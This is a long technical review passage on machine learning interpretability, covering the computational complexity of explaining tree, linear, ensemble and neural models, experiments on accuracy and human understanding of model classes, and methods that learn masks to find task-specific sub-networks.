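Many practical systems combine simple models by letting them vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how much voting reduces interpretability. They used the same four queries and added a fifth, the Shapley value, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a single tree, every query except minimum sufficient reason takes polynomial time. For an ensemble of trees, all five are hard even when each tree has a small fixed size, so the difficulty comes from the voting rather than the size of the trees.

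Having few trees helps more than having small ones. If the number of trees is fixed, a computer can answer every query except minimum sufficient reason in polynomial time by going through the combinations of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion such combinations, while 300 trees with 10 leaves each have 10^300, even though the total number of leaves is the same. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

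Linear models behave very differently, since an ensemble of only two makes both minimum change required and checking a sufficient reason hard. With five, minimum sufficient reason becomes as hard as it is for networks. The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. One linear model can test whether a total is at least the target and another whether it is at most the target, so together they can test for an exact match. Combining networks by voting doesn't make these questions harder, because a computer can quickly rewrite an ensemble of networks as one larger network.

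In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to rule lists and to decision sets, whose rules have no order. They looked for explanations from which nothing can be removed, a weaker requirement than being the smallest possible. Finding such an explanation takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is hard for rule lists and decision sets, even when every rule is short.

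One reason is that a rule in a list applies only if all the earlier rules have failed, so an explanation has to account for those rules too. This is manageable when there are few rules, so Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests is easy to explain. But a list with hundreds of rules may be much harder to explain than a tree, although surveys give both the same grade.

### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

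A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible combination of the remaining features, including unrealistic ones. A lender's model might reject a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and this impossible applicant would count as evidence that a proposed reason for approval is not sufficient. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies a common remedy, which uses a second model to detect unrealistic inputs so that the explanation can ignore them.

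They proved that, under mild conditions, answering a query is then at least as hard as answering it for the detector. Recognizing a realistic input is often harder than making the original prediction, so the detector may have to be a neural network even if the classifier is a small tree. With a neural network as the detector, minimum change required goes from polynomial time to NP-complete for both trees and perceptrons, and minimum sufficient reason rises to Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both.

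If the detector is a tree or decision diagram, queries about trees get no harder, because a computer can merge the two into one diagram. Two perceptrons do not generally merge into one, and the "minimum change required" query becomes NP-complete for a perceptron even if the detector is also a perceptron. This gives trees an advantage over linear models that the original comparison did not show, at least for users who care only about realistic cases.

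### Questions about a whole model

All these queries are about a single prediction, except for some that Ordyniak and colleagues studied. Queries can also be about which inputs matter to the model in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats both kinds as a search for a small set of inputs that meets a target probability. For example, a set is sufficient at the 75% level if, given its values, the model has at least a 75% chance of producing the same output.

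The lending rule shows why the two kinds of question differ. Suppose all eight applicants are equally likely. If we know nothing about the applicant (1, 1, 0), the chance of approval is 5/8. If we learn only that the applicant has no savings, it falls to 1/2, so the extra fact makes the actual decision less predictable. To average over all applicants, we draw one at random, keep the known facts, redraw the rest and check whether the decision stays the same. The probability that it does is 17/32 if we keep nothing and 18/32 if we keep the information about savings. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that an extra fact can never lower this average probability.

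That property makes a simple method work. A computer can start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time for as long as the probability stays above the target. When it can't drop any more, no smaller selection from the remaining inputs would meet the target. This guarantee fails for a single prediction, because removing two inputs together might keep the probability above the target even if removing either one alone would not.

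For questions about the whole model, the method takes polynomial time even for neural networks, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The corresponding question about a single prediction is NP-hard for networks, and a version with independent inputs is NP-hard even for decision trees. So a question about a network can be easier to answer than a question about a tree. The comparison is not quite fair, because with a fixed dataset the computer doesn't have to consider all the other possible inputs. An average over a dataset also doesn't explain individual decisions, such as why a lender rejected a particular applicant.

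Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, studied languages in which users can write their own queries. They showed that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, which continues without end beyond Σ₂ᵖ, an older language called FOIL can express a fixed question about decision trees that is at least as hard as every problem in that level. Yet FOIL cannot express minimum sufficient reason.

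Their replacement can express many yes-or-no queries about single predictions, including minimum sufficient reason and minimum change required. Evaluating any fixed query takes only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true and is often fast in practice. This works for every class of models in which a computer can check in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial input are positive and whether all are negative. These checks amount to checking a sufficient reason, which is easy for trees and perceptrons and hard for networks. The sufficient-reason row of the complexity table may therefore be the most informative, because so many other queries build on it.

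### Hard for a computer or hard for a person

Barceló and colleagues compare a formal notion of interpretability with a subjective one, and do not claim that their measure is the right definition. They acknowledge that the ranking depends on the chosen queries, and the theory does not determine which query a user should care about. A rejected applicant probably wants to know the minimum change required, while a regulator may want to count how many people a rule excludes. Trees and linear models are equally good for the applicant's query, but trees are better for the regulator's.

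The results also describe the worst case within a class of models, so a particular network may still be easy to explain. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, for example, there are only 1,048,576 possible cases, and a computer can answer all four queries by brute force. Proofs that finding the smallest circuit inside a network is hard also describe the worst case. Conversely, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, but that reason may list thousands of values, too many for a person to take in. Low complexity means that a computer can produce the explanation quickly, and only experiments with people can show whether the explanation helps them.

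Methods can give useful answers even when a problem is computationally hard. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, note that most existing methods for finding a change that reverses a decision are heuristics. They usually return a change that works, with no guarantee that it is the smallest. Artelt and colleagues show that finding a change that is provably close to the smallest can also be hard. If a law required companies to give the smallest possible change, they might therefore be unable to compute it.

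Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, dispute the idea that an interpretable model needs no separate explanation. The natural explanation of a tree's decision is the path that leads to it, but the path can contain facts that make no difference. Suppose the lender's tree tested for a job first, then savings and finally a home. The path for the applicant (1, 1, 0) would be "has a job, has no savings, has a home", although having a home is enough to determine the decision.

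Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one path lists five features and two are enough. In other trees, a path tests every feature when one would do. Rule lists have the same problem: in one of their examples, the rule that applies has five conditions, but any input that meets the first two gets the same answer, whichever rule applies to it. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found redundant paths in many published trees and in trees built by standard learning algorithms, and proved that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have them. They warn that in medicine, unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

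Removing the redundancy doesn't always leave one clear reason. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a tree that recognizes *Cattleya* orchids. For one plant, the path lists four features, but "fragrant flowers and sympodial growth" is sufficient, and so is a different set of three. The paper also reports a tree with 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for its classification of one image of a handwritten digit, none containing a superfluous pixel. Some of these reasons had little in common, so a user who saw only one could get a misleading idea of what the tree relied on.

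This criticism is strongest for people who want to know which facts mattered. A full path is still a correct explanation, and someone who only wants to verify a decision can follow it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves see good reason to use trees and rule lists, because computers can explain them efficiently in practice. For a tree, a computer can drop one feature at a time from the path and check whether the rest still guarantee the output. Izza and colleagues found that their algorithms for this take negligible time. The same procedure would work for a neural network in principle, but each check is coNP-complete.

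## Testing the ranking against accuracy and human understanding

Experiments can test two beliefs associated with the ranking of model classes: that more explainable classes are less accurate, and that people understand them better. The first is mostly wrong for tabular data but has better support for images. Results on the second are mixed because people's understanding depends heavily on a model's size and how much of it they see.

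### The falling curve

Many publications illustrate the first belief with a chart that plots accuracy against explainability and places the model classes along a falling curve. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, included one when it announced its explainable AI program. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) merged several such charts from the literature into one in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* In the merged chart, deep neural networks have the highest accuracy and the lowest explainability, followed by ensembles, support vector machines, decision trees and, at the other end, linear regression.

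Rudin objects that DARPA's chart doesn't come from any data. Its axes have no units, and it is unclear which algorithms would produce such a curve. Comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would be unfair. The chart also seems to assume a fixed dataset, whereas analysts usually study their first results, correct the data and train again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some about cables from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models were sparse, meaning that they used few inputs. One project can't show how often this happens, but Rudin gives a second example, the three-rule list that predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

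A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), says there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accepts that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy, particularly in extremely small models. This concession is significant because only small models are simulatable. The loss may often be minor, because for many problems a large number of different models come close to the lowest possible error, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is interpretable.

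### Accuracy on data in tables

Billa and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of interpretable methods. They used 216 real datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification (here, choosing between two categories). Their count of sixteen methods includes four twice because those four can do both kinds of task. They trained models more than 700,000 times in total.

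In regression, the methods had a stable order of accuracy, led by Explainable Boosting Machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Billa and colleagues could also predict fairly reliably from a dataset's characteristics which method would do better. In classification, they found no stable order, and such characteristics were not useful for predicting the better method. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

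These results don't settle whether explainable models are less accurate than black-box models, because none of the benchmark's sixteen methods is a black box. The benchmark tests only the part of the curve that covers interpretable models, and the curve fits poorly there. Billa and colleagues label symbolic regression as simulatable, the most demanding of the three levels of transparency, yet it was among the most accurate methods for regression.

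*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared black-box models with interpretable ones, mainly modern additive models. Billa and colleagues describe the outcome as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but note that the comparison used a narrower set of datasets and left out other interpretable approaches. It therefore supports additive models in particular, and a short decision tree might not perform as well.

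In their public policy study *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether Portuguese students would fail their final year and whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The most accurate black box, a tree ensemble called XGBoost, was right in 89% of cases on both tasks. Logistic regression reached 88% on both, and a single decision tree reached 82% for students and 86% for houses. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 77% for students and 75% for houses.

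The gap was larger on a measure closer to how a government might use the model. Suppose tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of all houses and choose those the model ranks highest. With XGBoost, 85% of the chosen houses were in the expensive group, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. For students, the best black-box and interpretable models tied at 77%. So even for data in tables, whether black-box models are more accurate can depend on the task and the measure.

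### Images, sound and text

Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is not informative on its own. But they argue that designers can make a network more interpretable without losing accuracy, for instance by having it compare a new image with known cases. This argument supports interpretability in general but not the ranking, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put every multi-layer network at the bottom. For images, a specially designed network may avoid the loss of accuracy that would probably come with a tree or a linear model.

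In a law review article, Babic and Cohen (2023) also accept that interpretable models can be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. But they think facing this trade-off openly is better than relying on post-hoc explanations of black boxes, which they call "fool's gold".

Herm and colleagues measured the accuracy and explainability of models on two medical tasks. One was to detect heart disease from 13 facts about each of 303 patients, and the other was to detect tumors in 3,762 brain scans. The table shows each model's accuracy and the median rating, from 1 to 7, that medical students gave its explanation.

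| Model | Accuracy, heart data | Rating, heart data | Accuracy, brain scans | Rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

On the heart data, linear regression was significantly less accurate than the other four models, which did not differ significantly from one another. On the brain scans, the network was by far the most accurate. But 2,079 of the scans, or 55%, show no tumor, so a program that always answered "no tumor" would be more accurate than linear regression and only slightly less accurate than the decision tree. These two models had barely learned the task, so they are poor evidence of how much accuracy is lost by choosing an explainable model. The network's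 lead of 23 percentage points over the random forest is more informative, although the forest is also a black box on the usual scales.

### How good an explanation looks

The ratings come from 100 students for the heart data and 101 for the brain scans. The students saw a picture of how each model reached particular predictions, in the form natural to that type of model, but were not told how accurate the models were. The neural network has no natural picture of this kind.

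The network received the lowest ratings on both tasks, as the textbook order implies, but the other ratings did not match that order well. Linear regression should have come first, but students rated the decision tree higher. The random forest should have been almost as hard to explain as the network, but students rated it nearly as highly as the single tree on one task and equally highly on the brain scans. Herm and colleagues suggest that this happened because they did not show participants all the trees in the forest. Participants who had to read 100 trees might have rated it very differently.

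The audience may also have affected the ranking. Over 40% of the students had no experience with AI, and Herm and colleagues think some may not have understood the pictures for linear regression and support vector machines. A statistician who works with coefficients every day might well prefer linear regression. In an earlier study with four datasets, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) found that perceived explainability does not fall smoothly as accuracy rises, and that the relationship varies with the situation.

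In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues changed only the explanation that came with the brain-scan network. Ninety-eight participants gave the network a median rating of 2 with no explanation. The rating rose to 6 when a picture marked the areas of the scan that were relevant to the prediction, and also when participants saw similar scans with their predictions. A picture of the areas that matter to the model in general raised it only to 3. The two most effective explanations thus brought the lowest-ranked class up to the best rating that any model received in the first experiment.

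A high rating doesn't mean that people understand the model. Rudin gives the example of a method that highlights the areas a network used in a photograph of a Siberian husky. The highlighted areas look essentially the same whether the method is explaining the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". A viewer who saw only the highlights for "Siberian husky" might find them convincing, even though they don't show what the network did with those areas. Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perception rather than understanding.

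### Predicting what a model will do

Bell and colleagues gave people tasks with right and wrong answers. They surveyed 168 people who worked in education about the student model and 168 who worked in real estate about the house model. Each person used one interpretable system, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some participants saw the forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants also saw the tree's diagram or the regression's formula, and each feature's overall importance for every system.

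Participants tried to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. In both surveys, they did about as well on each task with the black boxes as with the interpretable systems, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They also found the interpretable systems more confusing, and this difference was significant in both surveys. That contradicts the paper's discussion, where Bell and colleagues write that the two groups did not differ on any of the four measures.

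These averages hide large differences between individual systems. In the housing survey, people predicted the output significantly less accurately with the linear formula than with the tree. They also did worse with the random forest if they did not have SHAP. When people had to name the most important feature, the tree gave the worst results. With the linear formula, 71 of 84 people correctly named the house's grade. With the tree, most answers were split between three features, which received 30, 24 and 20 votes, so at most 30 of 76 people can have been right. Many participants chose a feature from the very top or bottom of the diagram, although the information about overall importance indicated a different one.

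The tree was therefore better for following one case and the linear formula for seeing what matters in general, so neither ranks higher for both purposes. Barceló and colleagues similarly found that some questions are easier for computers to answer about trees, and others about linear models.

The finding that black boxes did equally well is weaker than it may seem. Each person predicted only one output per system, and with two possible answers, a random guess would be right half the time. Participants could also use common sense, because a student with poor earlier grades is likely to fail whatever the model looks like. The people who used a black box also had the list of important features, which nearly gives the answer to the second task. Some participants misread that task and named the feature that mattered most for the individual case. The study did not include any neural networks,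 so it can't show whether people would predict those equally well.

### The same predictions in four presentations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, kept the class of model the same and varied its size and visibility. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and participants could either see its coefficients or not. The researchers built the two models and chose the apartments so that both models gave the same predictions in nearly every case, which meant that any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

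The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The rest saw the model's predictions for ten apartments, then guessed what it would predict for twelve new ones. They guessed most accurately when the model was visible and used only two features, as the researchers had expected, which confirms that a small, visible model is easier to simulate. A later analysis of the first two experiments found that people who could see all eight coefficients guessed less accurately than the other groups, including those who could not see any coefficients. Seeing the whole model seems to have made the task harder, even though a linear model with eight inputs is tiny by modern standards.

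Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to use it better. For ordinary apartments, people would have made more accurate estimates if they had followed the model more closely, but those with the small visible model did not follow it significantly more closely than those with the large hidden one. Seeing the coefficients did harm for one strange apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed $1,050,000 to the predicted price of $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients had all they needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see them. Those with the small visible model estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had much the same results.

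This harm depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the researchers did not find that visible coefficients made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the harm reappeared, except when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the strange layout. A warning may therefore help people catch a model's mistakes more than seeing its coefficients does.

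The hidden models in these experiments were simple linear formulas, so participants could learn much of their behavior from the ten examples. The behavior of a large neural network might be much harder to learn this way. The experiments are better evidence about the effects of size and presentation than about the difference between linear models and networks.

### What a model's class predicts

Complete information about a model can be harder to understand than partial information. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports a user study that compared several kinds of explanation, including the model's full architecture. Participants understood a chart of feature importance or a map of the model's decisions more accurately than the full architecture. Seeing the architecture first did not consistently improve their answers on later tasks.

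People also need to understand the features, as Lipton's decomposability requires. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets, one about phone company customers and one about signs of smoking. The researchers then took the ten most useful features for each prediction and kept the five that people understood best. The resulting models remained accurate and their explanations looked clearer, but the researchers have not yet tested whether users understand these explanations better.

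None of these experiments varied the class of model while keeping its size, features and audience the same, so they can't isolate the effect of class. Herm and colleagues compared a single tree with a forest of 100, and Bell and colleagues also compared small models with a large ensemble. The results do suggest that a model's class is a weak guide to how well people will understand it overall, but a better guide to which questions they will be able to answer about it. A tree gives people a path to follow for one case, a linear model gives them weights to compare, and a network gives them nothing comparable unless someone adds an explanation.

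Large networks remain hard to understand, but the experiments don't show how much of the difficulty comes from their size and lack of readable parts, and how much from their being networks. If size is the main obstacle, a person might be able to follow a small enough sub-network even when they can't follow the whole network. But the sub-network's inputs may be the activations of other neurons, and the person would still need to know what those activations mean.

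## Finding a task's sub-network by learning a mask

Trying every mask to find a task's sub-network is impossible, because even a network with 300 weights has 2^300 masks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2020, Csordás and colleagues presented a way to learn a mask by adjusting it gradually, much as training adjusts the weights. Most experiments with such masks date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current language models. Researchers nearly always found a sub-network that performed the chosen task, but it was much harder to show that the full network relied on it, and only for that task.

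### Learning which weights to keep

The method starts from a trained network whose weights no longer change. The researcher picks a target task, usually a subset of the original training examples, such as only the additions for a network that can add and multiply. Every weight then gets one new number, its logit *l*, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

probability of keeping the weight = σ(*l*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*))

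A logit of 0 means a 50% chance. Csordás and colleagues start every weight at 90%, which corresponds to a logit of about 2.2.

During mask training, the computer repeatedly draws a random mask from these probabilities. For each weight, it draws two random numbers *U1* and *U2* between 0 and 1 and calculates

*s* = σ((*l* − log(log *U1* / log *U2*)) / τ)

This formula is called the Gumbel-sigmoid. The temperature τ controls how close *s* tends to be to 0 or 1, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1. The mask entry *b* is 1 if *s* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The weight stays with probability σ(*l*), so a weight with a logit of 1 has a 73% chance of staying. If the two random numbers are 0.6 and 0.4, *s* is 0.83 and this weight stays. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, *s* is 0.15 and the mask deletes it.

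Training requires calculating how a small change in *l* would affect the error, which a simple coin toss with the same probabilities wouldn't allow. Because *b* jumps straight from 0 to 1 while *s* changes smoothly, the computer runs the network with *b* but treats *b* as if it were *s* when it calculates how to adjust the logits. This is called a straight-through estimator. The mask uses *b* rather than *s*, which would be simpler, because fractional entries could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

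The masked network runs on examples of the target task, with each weight multiplied by its *b*. Training adjusts the logits, and nothing else, to minimize

error on the target task + α × (sum of all logits)

The second term lowers every logit equally, and the error raises a logit again only if removing its weight makes performance on the task worse. After training, the weights with a probability above 0.5 form the sub-network. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters little.

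The choice of α matters much more. If it is too small, the masks keep weights the tasks do not need, so separate sub-networks appear to overlap. Too large an α makes the masks delete weights the tasks need. Csordás and colleagues recommend training a mask on the full original task, raising α until performance starts to drop, and then lowering it slightly. With α set this way, the results were fairly stable. Two masks trained independently for the same pair of image classes had an average IoU of 93%.

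### Adding and multiplying

Csordás and colleagues tested masks and their inverted versions on a network that adds or multiplies two two-digit numbers and outputs the last two digits of the result. Two extra inputs specify the operation. The network is feedforward (data passes through its layers once) and has 2,000 units in each layer.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
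|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition sub-network | 100% | 0% |
| All except the addition sub-network | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication sub-network | 1% | 100% |
| All except the multiplication sub-network | 20% | 17% |

Each mask isolates one operation so well that the addition sub-network usually adds even when its input specifies multiplication. The separation looks much weaker in the inverted tests, where one operation's weights are deleted. Deleting the addition weights also lowers the network's performance on multiplication by 31 percentage points. Multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the network can hardly add without the multiplication weights. The two operations share weights mostly in the first and last layers, where they use the same inputs and outputs.

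The two operations were even harder to separate in an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps. After either deletion, its accuracy was 6% or less on both operations. The masks therefore found some specialization, but not an independent sub-network for each operation.

### The same sum learned twice

Specialized parts would be most useful if the network could also reuse them. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use the same weights for both pairs. They gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, because a single set of weights for addition could not process both at once.

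The networks learned addition separately for each of the two sums. When the researchers deleted the first sum's sub-network from the feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum but stayed at 94% on the second. Deleting the second sum's sub-network left accuracy at 92% on the first sum and 21% on the second. The LSTM separated the sums almost perfectly. Its accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second after the first deletion, and 99% and 2% after the second deletion.

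Csordás and colleagues tested whether the method could detect shared weights by editing the trained feedforward network. They copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that both sums had to run through the same hidden layers. New masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers, which ruled out a failure to detect shared weights as the explanation for the earlier result.

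The researchers found a similar lack of reuse with handwritten digits. A network learned 11 versions of the same recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so the network could reuse its later layers. In this experiment, they trained masks and weights together and froze the weights that earlier versions used. New versions shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until the network ran out of free weights.

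Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks specialize but do not reuse weights. Whether two tasks share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks are. They suggest this is because reuse requires routing. The network would have to convert both pairs of numbers to the same form, send them to the same place and return each result to the right output. The same weights would have to both route and transform the data, which seems hard to learn.

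Someone explaining a network part by part who has worked out how one sub-network adds may have to start again for another that also adds, so there can be many more parts to explain than tasks the network performs.

### New combinations of familiar commands

SCAN is a dataset of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network has to translate into actions, such as "JUMP JUMP". Networks trained on some combinations of words often fail on others, and Csordás and colleagues used masks to investigate why. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of combination, then trained masks on restricted sets of commands. In one set, "jump" appeared only by itself, but other verbs appeared in combinations, so the examples still covered every rule.

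Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept its weights, and "jump twice" should still have worked. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "jump". Masks trained on easy school mathematics problems, such as simple derivatives and short sorting tasks, likewise made a transformer worse at hard problems of the same type. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had learned many specific patterns rather than general rules.

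The evidence for this inference is only moderate. The penalty on logits removes everything the restricted examples do not need, and a verb that only appears alone needs few connections. A network could have a general rule for "twice" and still need a separate connection between that rule and each verb. The mask would then cut the connection for "jump" and leave the rule intact. The masked networks also did significantly better on the missing combinations than networks trained only on the restricted set, so they had kept some of what they learned from the full data.

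### Weights for one class of image

Csordás and colleagues also studied convolutional networks, which recognize images with filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies at every position. The networks sorted images into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each class, they trained a mask on examples of the other nine. They excluded the output layer from masking because the mask could have disabled the class there just by disconnecting its output.

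In a small convolutional network, the masks reduced accuracy on the missing class by 40% to 60%, with little effect on the others. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the reduction reached almost 100%. The errors also showed for which classes the network relied on similar features. Without its airplane weights, the small network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

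These results show that a mask can disable one class selectively, but they may overstate how separate the classes were. When the training examples contain no airplanes, any sign of "airplane" in the output is an error, so deleting airplane detectors reduces the error even if they help other classes a little. How specialized the weights were also depended on how the network was trained. The small network used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Without dropout, removing the class-specific weights did considerably less damage.

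### A sub-network for every class

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of image. They masked whole filters instead of single weights and learned a separate mask for each class. Their objective comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep as little of its input as possible while keeping what the task needs. For each layer, the mask should minimize

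β × I(previous layer; masked layer) − I(original layer; masked layer)

Here I(*x*; *y*) is the mutual information, which measures how much *x* reveals about *y*, and β sets how much the method favors small sub-networks. After some approximations, the objective for a filter with response *r* and mask value μ becomes

β(μ*r*)² + (*r* − μ*r*)²

plus the classification error of the whole network. The first term penalizes keeping the filter and the second penalizes changing its response. Training adjusts μ between 0 and 1, and the sub-network keeps the filters that end above 0.5. Without the classification error, the best value of μ would be 1/(1 + β) for every filter, whatever its response. At the optimum, only the classification error can make the method prefer one filter to another.

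Accuracy rose sharply when images of each class went through that class's own sub-network. VGG16, a standard image network, went from 71.6% to 99.9%, and ResNet50 went from 76.1% to 99.9%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, VGG16 went from 55.4% to 99.3%.

However, these numbers are very weak evidence. The method trains and tests the goldfish mask only on pictures of goldfish, so a sub-network that answered "goldfish" to every picture would score 100%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a sub-network can output its own class whatever the image shows. The sub-networks also can't be used to improve a classifier, because choosing the right one requires already knowing the image's class.

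They therefore designed a more informative test. They joined four pictures from random classes into one image, ran it through the sub-network for one of those classes, and measured the hit rate, which is the share of activated positions that lay on that class's picture. A sub-network with no preference would have a hit rate of about 25%. In VGG16, the hit rate began to rise at the eighth of 13 layers and was highest in the last two. In ResNet50, it peaked in the 16th of 17 layers. DenseNet121, which has many connections that skip layers, had low hit rates throughout. A fourth network did well on objects but poorly on scenes.

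In VGG16 and ResNet50, the later filters in the goldfish sub-network respond more to goldfish than to other pictures. This is better evidence than the accuracy, but it doesn't show that the sub-network could tell when a picture contains no goldfish, as a real goldfish detector must.

In VGG16, the sub-networks for different classes overlapped heavily in the first seven layers, with an average IoU of roughly 90% or more in each, and much less in later layers. Hu and colleagues used the overlap between sub-networks to explain misclassifications. When VGG16 confused two ImageNet classes, their sub-networks had an average similarity of 78.6%, compared with 73.7% for other pairs. Confused classes had more similar sub-networks in all four networks and on both datasets, by 1.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In one example, VGG16 labeled a drake as a goose, and the goose sub-network was the most similar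 to the drake sub-network.

Shared filters may well contribute to such mistakes. But drakes also look like geese, and this resemblance could explain both the shared filters and the mistakes without either causing the other.

### Cutting parts out and recombining them

If sub-networks are self-contained, it should be possible to take them out and build new networks from them. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2022) called this "model disassembling and assembling" in *CNN LEGO*. They scored filters instead of learning masks, calculating how strongly each filter's output would raise the probability of a class and keeping the filters that scored above the average for their layer.

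Parts for a single class again reached about 100% accuracy in most cases, but a part that is only ever given one class has the same problem as the goldfish sub-network. Parts with several classes are a better test, and they often failed. When the researchers extracted a part for three CIFAR-10 classes from ResNet-50, accuracy on those classes fell from 93.8% to 42.3%. Combining parts from two separately trained networks was even harder. A five-class network assembled from two ResNet-50s scored exactly 20%, the same as if it always gave one answer.

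Some combinations did work. Two classes from the same VGG-16 reached 93.7% after reassembly, about the same as in the original network. The failed five-class network also reached 93.0% after one further pass through the training data. This recovery is useful for engineers who want to build new classifiers with little training, but it is weak evidence that the original parts were self-contained, because the extra training changed their weights.

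### Looking for the steps within a task

Researchers can also use masks to look for the intermediate steps of a single task. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out among four images. In one version, three images follow the rule that one shape is inside another and touches it, and the fourth breaks the rule. A network might judge "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or it might match each image to a memorized template for the whole rule.

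The researchers trained one mask to find a sub-network for "inside" and another for "touching". In the first kind of test example, the odd image failed only the "inside" condition, and in the second kind, it failed only the "touching" condition. If the network evaluates the conditions separately, the "inside" sub-network should do better on the first kind, and the network that remains after deleting that sub-network should do better on the second.

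They ran similar tests with the number of shapes and with grammar. In the grammar tasks, a small language model, BERT-Small, had to pick out the ungrammatical sentence, and they used masks to search for sub-networks that identified whether the subject or the verb was singular or plural. Unlike the Gumbel-sigmoid, the formula for these masks involves no random draws, and it gradually hardens the mask values from fractions into zeros and ones.

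In all 16 combinations of network, task and step, the sub-networks were significantly better at their own step than at the other one, but the deletion test gave a statistically significant difference in only 8. Sometimes only one of the two steps was separate. In ResNet50 networks that judged number and touching, a small sub-network seemed to handle touching, while the judgment of number was spread more widely. BERT-Small showed clearer separation if it had first trained on general text, but comparable pretraining made no obvious difference for images.

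Lepori and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that networks often divide a task into steps without being encouraged to. This conclusion is more optimistic than the one Csordás and colleagues drew from SCAN, but the two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Csordás and colleagues did not look for a sub-network that performs a step such as "repeat", and Lepori and colleagues did not test whether a network reuses its steps in new combinations.

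The optimistic result also calls for caution, because Lepori and colleagues chose their settings in a way that favors finding separate steps. For each network and step, they tried 24 settings, which differed in the learning rate, the mask's starting values and the layers the mask could change. Among the settings whose sub-network reached 90% accuracy on its own step, they chose the one with the strongest separation in the deletion test. They used different examples for the final results, but that does not remove the bias.

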